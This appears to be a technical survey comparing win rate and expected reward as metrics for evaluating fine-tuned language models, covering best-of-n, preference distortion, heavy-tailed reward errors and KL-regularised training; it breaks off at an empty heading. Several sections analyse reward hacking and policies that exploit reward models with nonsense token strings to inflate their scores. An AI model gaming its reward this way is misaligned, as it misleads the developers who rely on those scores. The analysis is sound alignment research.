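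Huang and colleagues measure how far a selection method's expected true reward falls short of that of a better policy it is trying to match. Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base policy's responses. They prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall smaller than a multiple of $\varepsilon$. Best-of-n can guarantee only a multiple of $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, even with the best choice of n. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, then $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ is 0.01, so if the multiples are similar, the bound for best-of-n is about ten times as large.

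The weakness of best-of-n comes from having only one setting, n. Raising it increases the chance that the batch contains an excellent response, but also the chance that it contains one the reward model scores far too high. Suppose the reward model scores 1% of the base policy's responses above all the others, although each is worth 1 point less than predicted. If its other predictions are accurate, the average squared error is only 0.01. But best-of-100 would return one of the overrated responses 63% of the time, because that is how often a batch of 100 would contain at least one.

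Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern in an experiment on school mathematics problems. As n grew, the chosen responses' predicted rewards kept rising, while their accuracy rose at first and then fell. The researchers propose a different selection method that limits how much more likely any response can become than it was under the base policy. It achieves the smaller shortfall, and its guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows.

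Sriraman and Block instead measure the shortfall in win rate against the base policy. They prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n comes within a logarithmic factor of the best guarantee any method can offer on this measure. Best-of-n still picks overrated responses when n is very large, so they also propose a variant that chooses at random from a fixed top fraction of the batch.

They attribute the different result to rare responses. Huang and colleagues proved best-of-n suboptimal using cases where a small set of responses that the base policy seldom gives has a large effect on expected reward. Such responses hardly affect the win rate, just as one response in an evaluation on n prompts can change it by at most 1/n.

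The metric is not the only difference between the two papers, however.

| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | High expected true reward | High win rate against the base policy |
| Error of the reward model | Average squared error | How often it misjudges which of two responses is better |
| Distance between the better policy and the base policy | Average ratio of their response probabilities | Amount of probability above a chosen multiple of the base policy's |
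| Best-of-n with a well-chosen n | Suboptimal in general | Optimal up to a logarithmic factor |

A reward model can do well on pairwise choices and badly on squared error, or the reverse. Doubling every predicted reward leaves all the pairwise choices unchanged but can create a large squared error. Tiny errors on nearly tied responses can reverse many pairwise choices while the squared error stays close to zero.

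Each error measure also suits the metric it accompanies. Squared error grows with the size of a mistake, so a small squared error limits how badly the reward model can misjudge even a rare response. Pairwise error counts a disastrous misjudgement the same as a trivial one. Sriraman and Block prove that pairwise error can therefore be arbitrarily small while the loss in expected reward is arbitrarily large, provided that rewards have no upper limit. In their construction, the reward model gives the same top score to a whole group of responses, but a small part of the group is really worth far less than the rest, and a selection method has no way to avoid that part.

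The two conclusions are therefore compatible, as Sriraman and Block acknowledge. When rewards are only 0 or 1, best-of-n is optimal by both metrics. With graded rewards, a method designed for one metric can do badly on the other. Sriraman and Block construct cases in which the selection method of Huang and colleagues has a win-rate shortfall many times larger than that of their own variant.

Best-of-n can also do well when judged by expected reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculated the highest expected reward that any policy could reach at a given KL divergence from the base policy. In experiments on safety and summarisation, best-of-n came close to that limit, while three common training methods fell well short. These experiments measured how efficiently each method raises a given reward, whereas Huang and colleagues study what happens to the true reward when the reward model is wrong.

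### What comparisons lose about strength of preference

So far we have assumed that the judge is one person with one set of preferences. Real users disagree, so a count of their choices can favour a response that is worse for them on average.

Suppose each user values responses on a scale from 0 to 1. Sixty per cent of users value response A at 0.6 and response B at 0.5. The other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. The average value is 0.36 for A and 0.70 for B, but if everyone chooses the response they value more, A wins 60% of the comparisons.

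*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how large this kind of loss can become. It defines a training method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average value any policy could achieve to the average value of the policy the method produces. Perfect training has a distortion of 1. In the example, a method that chose A would have a ratio of 0.70/0.36, or about 1.9.

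Under the assumed Bradley–Terry model, users sometimes choose the response they value less, and a setting $\beta$ controls how consistent they are. A user who values one response at 1 and another at 0 chooses the better one with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta})$. These inconsistent choices show how strong a preference is, because users split their choices more evenly when they care less about the difference. With enough comparisons from the same user, it would be possible to recover that user's values up to a constant and achieve a distortion of 1.

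Training data rarely contain that many comparisons from each person. If every user makes only one, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below a certain limit. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, write it as

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{\beta}+1}{e^{\beta}-1}$$

The table gives this limit for several values of $\beta$, together with A's win rate in the two-group example.

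| $\beta$ | A's win rate over B | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 42% | 1.08 |
| 5 | 38% | 2.5 |
| 10 | 44% | 5.0 |
| 20 | 53% | 10.0 |
| Users never choose inconsistently | 60% | No limit |

When users are fairly inconsistent, B wins most comparisons, in line with its higher average value. The 60% who slightly prefer A often choose B anyway, while the 40% who strongly prefer B almost never choose A. As users become more consistent, the 60% choose A more reliably, until A wins most comparisons. In this example, greater consistency therefore makes the win rate a worse guide to average value.

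The same analysis also counts against a simple version of the case for expected reward. RLHF fits one reward model to everybody's comparisons and trains a policy to score highly on it. Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about $\beta$ when $\beta$ is large, and that it can grow exponentially with $\beta$ when the policy must stay close to the base policy. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative, looks for a policy that no other allowed policy would beat more than half the time. Its worst-case distortion is about $\beta/2$, the lowest possible. So a method that works directly with win rates has a better guarantee on average value than one that maximises an average reward, because the fitted reward is not the average of what users value.

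These are worst cases, and real losses can be much smaller. Brodkey and colleagues tested Nash learning on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. The distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.28. Their own method, which can give different responses to different groups of users, reduced it to 1.08.

The coffee example has no very bad response. If the worst response is 100 points below the base and the best is 1 point above it, fitting both onto a scale from 0 to 1 shrinks a 1-point difference to about 0.01. For users to pick the better of two responses 1 point apart 73% of the time under the Bradley–Terry formula, $\beta$ would have to be about 101, and the lowest distortion any method could guarantee would be about 50. The possibility of a very bad response therefore makes single comparisons a much weaker basis for conclusions about average value.

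### Whether a single error can be undone

In practice, the choice between the metrics depends on what happens after a bad response. In *low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, calls a situation low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions". In such a situation, only average behaviour over a long period matters, because developers can collect data on what went wrong and retrain the system before the damage adds up.

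He makes this precise with three quantities: the largest loss $\rho$ that one decision can cause, the number of decisions $k$ made before retraining takes effect, and the total number of decisions $T$. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a well-behaved system, within a fixed multiple of $\rho k\sqrt{T}$. The average loss per decision then shrinks as $T$ grows. But if the largest possible loss is ten times as big, or if retraining takes ten times as long, the system needs a hundred times as many decisions to reach the same average. The guarantee is of little use when $\rho k$ is large compared with everything at stake.

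This is an argument for average value. It supports win rate only indirectly, because the worst loss is small when errors are recoverable, and that removes the main reason for the two metrics to disagree. Suppose the very bad response in the 200-prompt example deletes a user's files. If a backup exists, the loss might be only 10 points, and both metrics favour the fine-tuned policy. Without a backup, the loss might be 1,000 points, which puts the mean difference far below zero. The response is the same in both cases, so the evaluator has to score it according to where people will use the policy.

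If people can notice and easily undo any single error, win rate is a reasonable main measure, especially when the only data are judgments of which response is better. The evaluator should still check the size of ordinary losses. A policy that scores 1 point higher on 60 prompts and 2 points lower on 40 has a win rate of 60% but a mean difference of −0.2, even though none of its errors is serious.

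It matters whether people can notice errors, because Christiano warns that even when every decision is low-stakes, a situation can deteriorate through thousands of small changes that people don't understand. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes a case where the stakes are high and errors are hard to notice, in which AI agents do safety research that people find hard to check. A mistake could lead to the release of a misaligned AI before anyone catches it, so the agents have to get the work right the first time. Human approval doesn't show that such work is correct, so a high win rate from human judges wouldn't either.

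If one error could cause irreversible damage, a win rate above 50% is not enough to justify replacing the base policy. The evaluator should use expected reward, on a scale that reflects how severe the damage would be. If people cannot agree on the severity, the evaluator should set a maximum acceptable failure rate and reject any policy that exceeds it, whatever its win rate.

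## Whether the score registers how bad a response is

Expected reward reflects how bad a response is only if the scorer gives very bad responses very low scores. If the scorer in the 200-prompt example had scored the very bad response only 10 points below the base policy's response, both metrics would have favoured the fine-tuned policy, even though the response would have been just as harmful.

### What comparisons reveal about the size of a reward

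The Bradley–Terry model's predictions depend only on reward differences between responses to the same prompt. A constant $c(x)$ added to every reward on prompt $x$ therefore cancels:

$$[\,r(x,y)+c(x)\,]-[\,r(x,y_0)+c(x)\,]=r(x,y)-r(x,y_0)$$

*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review, explains that the scores for a single set of competitors have one arbitrary constant. If people compare only responses to the same prompt, each prompt has its own constant. *ResponseRank* (2025) adds that rewards are meaningfully comparable only between items connected by similar training comparisons.

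The constants cancel in paired differences, so they do not affect $\hat D$. But an evaluator who sorts one policy's responses by reward to find the worst ones may instead find responses to prompts with low constants. Sorting by paired difference avoids this problem.

The size of a large difference is a harder problem, because the better response soon wins almost every time.

| Reward gap | Chance that the better response wins | Expected upsets in 1,000 comparisons |
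| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 73% | 269 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 6.7 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.05 |
| 100 | almost exactly 100% | 0 |

Training the reward model has the same difficulty. The standard training loss widens the gap between the preferred response's reward and the other's, with a gradient equal in size to the probability the model gives to the other response being preferred. That probability is 0.27 at a gap of 1 and 0.007 at a gap of 5, about 40 times smaller. Once the model scores a disastrous response 5 points below a good one, training therefore does almost nothing to move it to 100 points below.

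Large gaps between rewards also depend on choices unrelated to harm. If a reward model ranks every training pair correctly, doubling all its rewards lowers the loss further, so the loss has no minimum at any finite scale. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou et al., 2026) proves this for two related losses, and the same argument applies to the standard one. The final gaps between rewards therefore depend partly on when training stopped and on any penalty for large values.

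Even exact win probabilities may not measure how much an improvement matters. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares two improvements that people would choose almost every time: correcting an obvious spelling mistake and replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. The Bradley–Terry model gives both the same reward gap. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm that uses only such choices can always pick the model its developer would prefer, because the choices don't determine how much an improvement on one prompt is worth relative to an improvement on another.

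Raters can also miss the harm altogether. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) studies raters who read inattentively and fall back on habits, such as preferring concise answers or familiar formats. A Bradley–Terry reward can fit these habits perfectly, as if they reflected quality. Without further assumptions, we cannot tell from the comparisons whether raters didn't value something or didn't notice it. A dangerous answer in a familiar format could therefore score well.

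### Bounded scales

Many evaluators avoid learned rewards and ask a person or a model to grade each response on a fixed scale, which limits how much one bad response can lower the mean. On a scale from 1 to 10, a response's score can drop by at most 9 points, so one response among 200 can move the mean by at most 9/200, or 0.045.

If ordinary differences in the example stay at 1 point on a 1–10 scale and the very bad response loses by the full 9, the mean is (41 − 9)/200, or +0.16. The failure rate at which the mean turns negative rises from one prompt in 501 to one in 46. The 1–10 scale shrinks only the very bad response's loss, whereas dividing every reward by 100 would shrink all differences in proportion.

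A scale with more points could better distinguish bad responses from very bad ones, but judges may use it less well. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared three scales and found that model judges agreed with people most on 0–5 and least on 0–10. On the 0–5 scale, one response in 200 can move the mean by at most 0.025.

Judges may not use the whole scale either. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared model judges with human graders on essays from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, scored from 0 to 1,000. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of essays 62 points higher than the human graders did and the strongest fifth 216 points lower, so the gap between the two groups was 278 points smaller in the judges' scores. Some of this compression may come from noise in the human scores, because an essay that one grader marks unusually low tends to get a more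 average mark from anyone else. Rank correlations, a common way to check a judge, cannot detect compression.

### Clipping and sigmoid transforms

An evaluator can also impose a bound after scoring by clipping, which replaces any value beyond a chosen limit with the limit. In the example, clipping paired differences at any limit below 41 points makes the mean positive. At a limit of 1, every win counts +1 and every loss −1, so the mean is (120 − 80)/200, or 0.2, which is the 60% win rate rescaled ($2\hat W-1$). Expected reward therefore gradually becomes equivalent to win rate as the limit is lowered.

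A sigmoid transform, such as the logistic function, smoothly maps all rewards to between 0 and 1. Suppose every base response in the example has a reward of 0. After the transform, an ordinary win raises the score by 0.23, an ordinary loss lowers it by 0.23, and the very bad response lowers it by 0.50, so it now counts about as much as two ordinary losses. The mean change is +0.045.

The result also depends on the level of the rewards. If every base response has a reward of 5 instead, with the same paired differences, the transformed mean is −0.007. It would be negative even without the very bad response, because the sigmoid flattens towards the top, so a 1-point loss lowers the transformed score 2.7 times as much as a 1-point gain raises it. An arbitrary constant added to every reward cancels in ordinary paired differences, but it can change the sign of the result after a sigmoid. Applying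 the sigmoid to each paired difference removes the constant, but the average is then the fractional win rate of 54.5% from earlier.

Whether a bound is acceptable depends on what the extreme scores mean. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives the example of an AI that trades shares. Its profits and losses are sometimes enormous, and clipping them would remove its incentive to treat the largest ones differently from those at the bound. The paper contrasts this with Atari games, where researchers have long clipped changes in score to between −1 and 1 because the raw score was not the real goal. If low safety scores measure real harm, bounding them is more like clipping the trading AI's losses.

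### One reward that is wrongly huge

A scorer can make the opposite mistake and give a worthless response an enormous reward. Suppose the fine-tuned policy loses by 1 point on 120 prompts and wins by 1 point on 79. On the last prompt the two responses are equally good, but the scorer gives the fine-tuned policy's response a reward 100 points too high. The mean paired difference is +0.295, even though the policy is worse, and the win rate is 40%. Both figures would be the same if fine-tuning had actually removed a disastrous response, so the evaluator has to read the response to tell the two cases apart.

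A ceiling on rewards with no floor limits the gain from a falsely high reward but gives full credit for avoiding a very bad response. If the base response on the last prompt has a reward of 0 and the ceiling is 5, the false reward adds only 5 points and the mean falls to −0.18. Replacing a response worth −100 with one worth 0 still earns the full 100 points, because neither reward reaches the ceiling. The evaluator has to apply the ceiling to rewards, not paired differences, and set it relative to the usual rewards on each prompt. A ceiling can also help in training. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) found that lowering it reduced reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without getting better.

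Kwa and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when this kind of error is heavy-tailed. They treat the measured reward as the true value of a response plus an error. A distribution has a heavy upper tail if the probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. Extreme values are then much more common than under a normal distribution, though still rare.

By their theorem, if the base policy's reward has a heavy upper tail, then for any target expected reward, however high, and any limit on KL divergence from the base policy, however small, some policy meets both. If the heavy tail comes only from error in the reward, that policy's true value need not rise.

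The proof constructs such a policy by making responses with rewards above $t$ more common, so that they occur with probability $c/t$. They then add at least about $c$ to the mean, whatever $t$ is. The divergence is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{\Pr[\text{reward}>t]}$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence shrinks to zero as $t$ rises. The table gives the divergence for a gain of about 10 points, with one heavy tail and one light tail.

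| Reward threshold $t$ | How often the new policy exceeds it | Divergence if the base exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$ | Divergence if the base exceeds $t$ with probability $e^{-t}$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In the first row, the new policy behaves like the base 99% of the time, so its win rate against the base is about 50.5%, even when the winner is the response with the higher faulty reward. When mean reward rises a lot but the win rate is close to 50%, the highest-scoring responses are therefore worth inspecting.

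Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the KL penalty can raise the true value without limit if the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value. They doubt that the errors of real reward models are independent of it.

### Which tail researchers have measured

Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models of the time, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 strings of random text with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The rewards looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, except that Starling's results on random text were ambiguous. The highest-scoring text found by a direct search scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. A policy that produced that text 1% of the time would raise mean reward by less than 0.03 at a divergence of more than 13.

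These tests covered the upper tail of the rewards, where the theorem applies. An evaluator worried about very bad responses needs to know how the score behaves in the lower tail. Rewards in the Llama sample were skewed to the left (they stretched further on the low side), but the study doesn't examine whether the lowest-scoring texts were the worst.

The 2026 studies also concentrate on high rewards, though they don't all mean the same thing by "tail". Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, report that common open reward models still look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They therefore created heavy tails artificially by raising the size of each reward to a power of up to 10 and keeping its sign. With a power of 8, a reward of 2 becomes 256 and a reward of −2 becomes −256, so both tails stretch while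 the order of the responses stays the same.

In a second experiment, they trained a policy to exploit a reward model with strings of tokens, the units of text that a model reads. The scores had a heavy upper tail without any transform, and high-scoring outputs of this kind can be nonsense. So a reward model that looks light-tailed on ordinary responses may give heavy-tailed scores to the outputs of a policy trained against it.

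In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) checked whether the answers that a reward model ranked in its top eighth were correct more often than average. Across 13 reward models and five tasks, the check failed in 6 of the 65 combinations, all in code generation. In one of these, choosing the program that Starling ranked highest out of 32 produced a correct program less often than choosing at random, by 16.5 percentage points. Because the check uses only ranks, it gives the same result whether a faulty reward is too high by 1 point or by 1,000.

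*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimates the upper tail of the rewards separately for each prompt, after rescaling them to run from 0 to 1. On that scale no reward can be extreme, and "heavy tail" means that many responses score near the maximum. The estimate helps to choose among responses that look good, but it doesn't measure how bad a bad response is.

### Whether the size of a score can be trusted

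Judges are often better at ranking responses than at scoring them. Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, reanalysed 480 responses that a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, had scored from 0 to 1, using scores from the stronger GPT-5 as the reference. The small model's scores had a correlation of only 0.39 with the reference scores. It gave exactly 0.85 to 61% of the responses, and using its scores directly as predictions of the reference scores was slightly less accurate than guessing the average every time. Yet when it gave two responses different scores, its ranking matched GPT-5's 73.6% of the time. Sood concludes that such a judge is better suited to estimating win rates than average scores, but adds that win rates alone are not enough for safety thresholds.

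A smaller part of the same data is more encouraging about large failures. Sood compared base responses with those of three other policies on the same prompts, one of them deliberately unhelpful. In 20 comparisons with the unhelpful policy, GPT-5 favored the base response by an average of 0.645 and the small judge favored it by 0.543. The judge tied twice and was right the other 18 times. Against the other two policies, it tied in 21 of 29 comparisons and was right in only four of the remaining eight. A score can therefore register a large difference even when it is useless for small ones. But a harmful answer may not be as easy to spot as an unhelpful one, and both scorers here were models.

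Better training data can also make the sizes of reward differences more reliable. Afsharrad and colleagues used comparisons in which people rated how much better one response was on a seven-level scale from −3 to +3. Their method learns a set of thresholds along with the rewards, and the reward difference has to fall between the thresholds for the level that people chose. On a standard benchmark, this reward model misranked 282 pairs, against 433 for a standard Bradley–Terry model. In the pairs it misranked, it scored the worse response higher by 0.501 points on average, against 3.827 for the standard model. Its largest error was below 2.5 points, while the standard model's errors reached about 20. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 20-point lead for the worse response means odds of about 485 million to one in its favour.

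The two models may use different units, which weakens the comparison of their error sizes. Dividing all of the standard model's rewards by 8 would shrink its average error to about 0.5 without correcting any rankings. Another test avoids this problem by fitting thresholds to the competing models as well. On 448 new pairs, the new method predicted the exact level 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. The best results among three competitors, which also used the graded data, were 16.1% and 48.7%. This is better evidence that the reward differences measure strength of preference. However, the top level is open-ended, so a much worse response and a disastrous one can get the same label.

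A score measured in money has no maximum. Whitfill and Slocum collected about 25,000 judgments by asking people how much they would pay to replace the worse of two responses with the better one. In one pair, the worse answer to a question about data structures was only a spreadsheet error code, and the improvement was worth 6.34. In another, both answers were accurate but one was more formal, and the improvement was worth 0.13. The payments were hypothetical, and naming an amount took people roughly 6–10% longer than only choosing a response.

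A model trained on these payments predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices. Part of that advantage may again come from units, since choices contain no information about the scale of the payments. Very large payments were also rare after adjustment for differences between raters, so the data may include few disastrous responses.

Calibration tests also don't establish whether the score registers how bad a response is. *WildReward* (2026) describes a reward model whose rescaled score gaps predict how likely it is to have picked the better response, with an average error of 2.76 percentage points. The gap is therefore a good measure of confidence, but it can be the same size whether the worse response contains a spelling mistake or recommends a lethal dose.

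Ranking accuracy, the usual test of a reward model, also doesn't measure whether the score reflects how bad a response is, because it counts every misranked pair equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* argues that errors on low-reward responses often do little harm in training, because training generally moves a policy away from any response that scores below its current average, no matter how far below. A reward model can therefore train a policy well even if it can't measure how bad a very bad response is.

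### Testing the scorer on graded responses

An evaluator can test this by scoring responses whose severity people have already graded. The set should include ordinary good and poor responses as well as harmful ones, preferably to the same prompts, so that subtracting the score of a good response to the same prompt removes any constant specific to that prompt. Harmful and harmless responses should be similar in length and format, or the scorer might separate them by style.

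People have to do the grading. One possible source of grades is *First, do NOHARM* (2025), in which an expert panel graded the harm of clinical actions. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) has a useful four-level scale that combines the severity and likelihood of harm, but a model assigned the grades, and it might make the same mistakes as the scorer. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) tests whether models can pick the less severe of two violations. This is a good start, but it checks only which violation is worse, not by how much, and many of the test pairs come from the same procedure as the training data.

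The table shows average scores from three invented scorers. The last row gives the mean paired difference in the 200-prompt example, assuming the very bad response gets the scorer's average score for severe harm and the base model's response to the same prompt is an ordinary good one.

| Grade given by people | Scorer A | Scorer B | Scorer C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary good response | 1 | 1 | 1 |
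| Ordinary poor response | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate harm | −10 | −1 | 0 |
| Severe harm | −100 | −2 | 0 |
| Mean difference in the example | −0.30 | +0.19 | +0.20 |

Scorers A and B put the grades in the same order, so a ranking test would not distinguish them. But B penalizes severe harm only as much as three ordinary losses, so its average would not reveal the disaster. If individual scores for different grades rarely overlap, the evaluator can repair B by replacing each score with a value that reflects how bad that grade really is. The evaluator cannot repair C this way, because C gives harmful and merely poor responses the same score. An evaluator with a scorer like C needs a different scorer, or people to read the responses.

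## How the training objective affects the two metrics

Some fine-tuning methods raise a policy's average reward, and others raise the chance that its response beats another. Progress on one metric doesn't guarantee progress on the other, so an evaluator should find out which one the developers optimised. The choice of metric also affects how strongly training discourages a very bad response.

Many methods subtract a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the base policy. Yang and colleagues set out the two objectives side by side:

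$$\text{Expected reward: } R(\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\qquad\qquad \text{Win rate: } W-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Each objective has an exact solution, called the optimal policy. Real training only approximates it, but it shows what each objective encourages.

### The optimal policy for expected reward

Take a single prompt $x$. Multiply the base probability of every response by $e^{r/\beta}$, then divide by a constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to 1:

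$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Rearranging gives $r=\beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_0)+\beta\log Z$. If we substitute this into the objective for any policy $\pi$, we get

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r)$$

Only the second term depends on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so $\pi_r$ is the optimal policy. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used the same formula to calculate their limit on expected reward.

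The constant $Z$ cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt. If one scores $L$ points lower than the other, training multiplies its odds relative to the other by $e^{-L/\beta}$.

| β | Odds of a response 1 point worse | Odds of a response 100 points worse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | × 0.37 | × 4 in 10<sup>44</sup> |
| 10 | × 0.90 | × 0.000045 |
| 100 | × 0.99 | × 0.37 |

When β is 10, training hardly changes the balance between ordinary good and poor responses, but it makes a very bad response about 22,000 times less likely relative to a good one. Training on expected reward therefore removes the worst responses first, provided their rewards really are that low.

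### The optimal policy for win rate

Let $q(x,y)$ be the chance that response $y$ beats a random base response to the same prompt, with a tie counted as half. This is the response's quantile under the base policy: a response with $q=0.9$ is better than about 90% of base responses. A policy's win rate is the average of $q$ over its own responses, so win rate is also an expected reward, with $q$ in place of $r$. The same derivation gives

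$$\pi_q(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{q(x,y)/\beta}$$

The exponent now lies between 0 and 1/β, so training can reduce the odds of the worst response relative to the best by at most a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, whether the worst response is slightly clumsy or disastrous.

In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a training method on this result. For each training prompt, they sampled 100 responses from the base policy and scored them with a reward model. During training, the reward for a new response was the share of those 100 that it beat. They call this a calibrated reward and prove that it stays the same under any transformation of the original rewards that keeps their order. Lowering the worst response's original reward from −10 to −100 therefore does not change its calibrated reward.

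The method achieved a higher win rate than earlier methods at a given KL divergence on helpful and harmless dialogue, and roughly matched the best of them on summarisation, with a larger model as the judge. These tests measured only win rate, so they don't show whether the remaining losses became more or less severe.

### Comparing the objectives at equal KL divergence

The KL penalty coefficient β is on a different scale in each objective. For expected reward, β is in reward points, so if every reward is multiplied by ten, β must also be multiplied by ten to get the same policy. For win rate, β is on the scale of a probability, so multiplying the rewards by ten doesn't change the policy. A fair comparison of the two objectives therefore uses policies with the same KL divergence from the original model.

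Suppose the base policy has three possible responses to a prompt, with rewards of 1, 0 and −100. With β set to 1 in both objectives, the policy trained for expected reward ends at a divergence of 0.12 from the base policy, and the one trained for win rate ends at 0.03. Training for win rate reaches 0.12 if β is lowered to about 0.48.

| | Base policy | Optimal for expected reward | Optimal for win rate |
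| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good response (1) | 50% | 73.5% | 74.0% |
| Poor response (0) | 49% | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| Very bad response (−100) | 1% | almost exactly 0% | 0.31% |
| Expected reward | −0.50 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| Win rate against the base | 50% | 61.9% | 62.0% |

Training for win rate raises win rate by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points more than training for expected reward does, but it leaves almost a third of the failures in place. Win rate alone would barely distinguish the two policies.

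Both policies are still better than the base on both metrics. This holds for any such optimum on a single prompt if the rewards are accurate, because both formulas shift probability from lower-reward responses to higher-reward ones, which cannot reduce either metric.

A conflict like the one in the 200-prompt example must therefore come from something these formulas leave out. One source may be that a model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a change that helps on most prompts can make responses worse on a few. Suppose training could only accept or reject the example's fine-tuned policy as a whole, and ignore the KL penalty. Training for win rate would accept the policy because it wins 60% of the time, but training for expected reward would reject it because its mean paired difference is −0.295. A conflict can also arise because the reward model misses a flaw, or because the same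 action sometimes leads to a good result and sometimes to a disaster.

### The logarithm of the quantile and best-of-n

A small change to the win-rate objective makes it much harsher on the worst responses. Use $\log q$ as the reward instead of $q$, and set 1/β to $n-1$. The multiplier in the optimal policy becomes

$$e^{(n-1)\log q}=q^{\,n-1}$$

This gives exactly the best-of-n distribution when rewards are continuous, so that ties are negligible. Best-of-n returns a particular draw only if the other $n-1$ draws are all worse, which has probability $q^{n-1}$. Any of the $n$ draws could be the winner, so the probability density of response $y$ is

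$$\pi_{\text{best-of-}n}(y\mid x)=n\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,q(x,y)^{\,n-1}$$

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) derives this connection, with a correction for ties, to train a policy that behaves like best-of-n but needs only one draw. The paper notes that the logarithm rewards avoiding bad responses more than finding excellent ones. As $q$ approaches zero, $\log q$ falls without limit, whereas $q$ cannot fall below zero.

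Best-of-$n$ returns a response from the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ only if all $n$ draws come from that fraction, so the probability of returning such a response is $\varepsilon^n$. *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026) proves the same formula for the quantile of the best draw. For the worst 1% of responses and $n=4$, the probability is $0.01^4$, or one in 100 million.

At the same KL divergence, the plain win-rate objective produces very bad responses far more often than best-of-n does. Best-of-4 has a divergence of log 4 − ¾, about 0.64, and a win rate of 80.0%. The optimal policy for win rate at that divergence wins 80.4% of the time, but it returns one of the worst 1% about once in 2,700 responses, which is about 37,000 times as often as best-of-4. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) also shows that best-of-n comes close to the highest possible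 win rate at a given divergence, but its curves don't cover the worst responses.

Best-of-n uses only how the responses rank, so it suppresses the worst 1% equally strongly whether they are harmless or disastrous. It needs more draws to suppress a larger fraction. If 20% of the base responses to a prompt are very bad, best-of-4 still returns one of them 0.16% of the time.

A policy trained to imitate best-of-n may also fall short of these figures because its developers have to estimate the quantiles. Sessa and colleagues used 16 samples per prompt in one experiment, which is usually too few to distinguish a response in the worst 1% from one in the worst 0.01%, since both score below all 16. Errors in the quantiles matter more as $n$ grows, so Sessa and colleagues recommend training repeatedly with a small $n$. For example, applying best-of-2 to a best-of-2 policy is equivalent to best-of-4.

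### Training for several attempts

The usual win rate compares one response from each policy. Some systems generate several programs and keep the one that passes the most tests, so only the best attempt matters. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) derives the optimal policy for this case. The objective is the expected reward of the best of $k$ responses, with the base quantile as the reward and the usual KL penalty. With $k=1$, it is the plain win-rate objective.

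A larger $k$ can make training more tolerant of bad responses. By their formula with β at 0.5, the worst response keeps 31% of its base probability when $k$ is 1 and 58% when $k$ is 2. The best response rises to 2.3 times its base probability when $k$ is 1 and 2.6 times when $k$ is 2. A larger $k$ is sensible if tests will catch the bad responses, but not if the user receives a single unchecked response.

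Matrenok and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on programming problems, using the share of tests passed as the original reward, and evaluated it on harder problems. Training with $k=1$ typically gave the largest gain when the model had one attempt, while $k=2$ and $k=4$ did better when it had many attempts. These results concern the best program in each batch, not the worst. The formula is only approximate here because programs often tie by passing the same number of tests.

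Someone trying to make a model misbehave can also sample many times, but will keep the worst response. Balashankar and colleagues therefore trained policies for a worst-of-4 comparison, in which each policy gives four responses and is judged by its worst. They replaced $q$ with $-e^{-10q}$, which rises steeply at low quantiles and is almost flat elsewhere. On the harmlessness data, this raised the worst-of-4 win rate by up to 5% over the best existing method. The new reward can't fall below −1, so the training signal for a bottom-ranked response still doesn't depend on how harmful it is.

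### When the reward model misses the flaw

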